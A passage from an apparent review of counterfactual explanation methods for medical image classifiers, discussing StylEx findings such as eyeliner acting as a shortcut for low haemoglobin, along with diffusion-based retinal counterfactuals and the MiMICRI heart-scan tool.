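The cataract classifier served as a positive control, a test with a known answer, because doctors can recognise cataracts (clouding of the eye's lens) in these photographs. One attribute that raised the classifier's score was a set of spokes growing from the edge of the lens towards its centre, which is a well-known form of cataract. Another was a dimmer red reflex, the reddish light that the retina reflects through the pupil. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the same small area for both. StylEx found two separate, recognisable signs, which is good evidence that the procedure can find real ones.

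The classifier for low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, gave higher scores when the blood vessels on the white of the eye became less prominent, which fits what doctors know about anaemia. It also gave higher scores when the eyeliner on the upper lid became thicker and denser. Eyeliner doesn't affect haemoglobin, but it can help to predict low haemoglobin because it indicates that the patient is probably a woman, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

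Lang and colleagues could check part of this explanation because they had also trained the classifiers to predict sex and age over 60. The eyeliner attribute also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. This supports the panel's explanation but doesn't prove that the haemoglobin prediction depends on sex, since the same edit could affect the two outputs for different reasons. The panel wanted the problem fixed before anyone considered using such a classifier. It also asked whether the effect would hold for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner, because the dataset was not very diverse.

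In the study, a paler eyelid margin raised the predicted probability of an HbA1c of 9% or more. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months. The panel suggested that the pallor might be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which line the eyelids and are more often diseased in people with diabetes. It listed other possible causes, including medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup.

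This result also calls for caution because the classifier had the lowest AUC of the eight, 0.702, and because every patient in the dataset already had diabetes. The classifier was therefore separating poorly controlled diabetes from better controlled diabetes. The higher rate of gland disease among people with diabetes doesn't explain the result by itself. The disease would also have to be worse in those with higher blood sugar, as Lang and colleagues suggest it is. They add that nobody should use the eyelid margin alone as a screening test.

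A heatmap for either of the last two classifiers might have highlighted only the eyelid. The study did not include heatmaps, so it can't show how much the panel would have inferred from them.

### Stories that fit either direction

Experts can usually think of a reason why a feature might predict a disease, which makes their explanations hard to test. In the study, one attribute for the HbA1c classifier was a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. The medical experts first saw it without knowing which way it moved the score. They expected it to raise the predicted probability of high HbA1c, reasoning that older patients would have had worse blood sugar control over time, but it lowered the probability.

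The panel then looked at the source of the data, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. Older patients who remained in the programme therefore tended to be healthier, and plots of the data supported this. Asking experts to predict the direction of an association before they see it takes little effort and would be a sensible rule for every attribute.

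The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black if the collarbones sat lower in the X-ray. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, where the beam passes from front to back. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are hospitalised more often, but that would have linked higher collarbones, not lower ones, to Black patients. Lang and colleagues found that 75.9% of White patients' X-rays in the dataset were of this kind, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. This difference could explain why the classifier associated lower collarbones with Black patients, but the panel still called for further investigation. For another attribute, more visible bones, the panel declined to conclude that the difference was biological, since diet, environment or other unmeasured factors could also be responsible.

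The paper is inconsistent about how exposure relates to the classifier's predictions. The preprint's abstract links underexposed chest X-rays to a prediction of "abnormal", whereas its results link overexposed, darker ones to that prediction. The journal version has the same contradiction, and its discussion refers to "low exposure". The results are more likely to be right, because the detailed list of attributes also has "over exposure" and darker images, and more exposure does make an X-ray darker. The mistake may have arisen because underexposed pictures are the dark ones in ordinary photography. The panel suggested that the link arises because portable X-rays of sicker patients vary more in exposure, which would fit a shortcut in either direction. Anyone trying to remove the shortcut would need to know which images the classifier wrongly labels as abnormal.

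### Limits of the method

Lang and colleagues' method finds attributes that change the classifier's score. They don't claim that these attributes cause disease or that disease causes them, and they treat the possible reasons as hypotheses for other studies to test. They recommend the method for understanding classifiers and datasets, but warn that it may not consistently explain a classifier's result for an individual patient.

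The experts couldn't interpret some of the attributes. They could see the animation changing but couldn't clearly describe the change or explain it. This seriously limits discovery, because an unknown sign of disease may well be one that doctors have no words for. Large changes can also produce unrealistic images.

Training on 512 by 512 pixel images took eight days on four Google TPU v3 chips. Because StyleGAN works best on uniform pictures, Lang and colleagues expect trouble with ordinary photographs of skin conditions, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary a lot.

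### An audit of skin classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. They used a generator to alter pictures of skin lesions until a classifier's output changed, and dermatologists described the differences. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance, which should not matter.

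Lang and colleagues list this work among methods that show how an image changes with its class but don't separate the attributes. In such an audit, the dermatologists have to separate them by noticing and naming each difference. Leaving this step to people makes the images easier to produce for varied pictures, but working out how much each difference affected the score takes further experiments.

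### Retinas from a diffusion model

A generator trained without the classifier may fail to draw disease. In the original StylEx experiments, such a generator produced only healthy retinas. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal images*, addressed this problem by changing the training data. Only 480 of the 46,921 training images in their main collection, about 1%, showed the two most serious stages of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They added 1,521 such images from two other collections and trained the diffusion model on diseased retinas as often as healthy ones.

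They then made the counterfactuals with DVCE, which guides the diffusion model with the classifier and an adversarially trained helper model. Each image took a little over a minute.

When researchers used only an adversarially trained classifier to make a diseased retina look healthy, it covered the lesions with unnatural blood vessels. Ilanchezian and colleagues also object to an earlier StyleGAN method, apparently StylEx, because its images begin to show signs of disease before the classifier's decision changes. This objection seems weak, because the classifier's score has to rise before it crosses the decision threshold, and something in the image has to make it rise.

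Ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from real ones. They couldn't do so with retinal photographs, and the generated photographs contained clinically meaningful lesions. They did better than chance with OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, although the generated scans also looked realistic.

This is good evidence that a diffusion model can add signs of disease to an image of a healthy eye, which removes one of the main doubts about using such models in medicine. Ilanchezian and colleagues see uses in teaching doctors and patients, which depend on realistic images and correct lesions. The study is weaker evidence that the method can audit a classifier, because DVCE's helper, rather than the classifier, may have determined which lesions were drawn.

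Some generative methods in medical imaging don't use a classifier. Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025), in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*, use written prompts to turn an abnormal chest X-ray into a normal one, then subtract one image from the other to map what the generator treats as abnormal. The map may help a doctor find disease, but it can't expose a classifier's shortcut. Siddiqui and colleagues preferred diffusion models partly because GANs sometimes produce round blobs, which could look like a clot or a tumour.

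### Letting doctors choose the change

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets doctors choose what to change in an image, whereas in most of these methods an algorithm chooses and doctors interpret the result. It works on heart scans in which software has already marked the main parts, such as the left ventricle (the chamber that pumps blood to the body) and its muscle wall. To explain why a classifier predicted high blood pressure, a doctor might replace the patient's muscle wall with one from a patient for whom the classifier predicted normal blood pressure. The classifier then scores the combined scan. Since high blood pressure thickens this muscle, the doctor can test whether the replacement shifts the prediction toward normal, as expected.

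The replacement parts come from real patients, so there is no generator that could invent details. Guo and colleagues correctly conclude that any change in the prediction must come from the replaced part. But replacing the part changes its brightness and texture as well as its thickness, and a poor fit at the border could also affect the classifier.

Two medical experts who tried the tool found it helpful for judging which parts of the heart mattered and for comparing the classifier with medical knowledge. They also doubted whether some of the combined hearts could exist, because the parts of a heart depend on one another in shape and function. Two people are too few to measure whether the tool improves decisions. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which counterfactuals worked better than saliency explanations in clinical decision making and made people less likely to rely on wrong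 AI outputs, but it used tables of patient data, not images.
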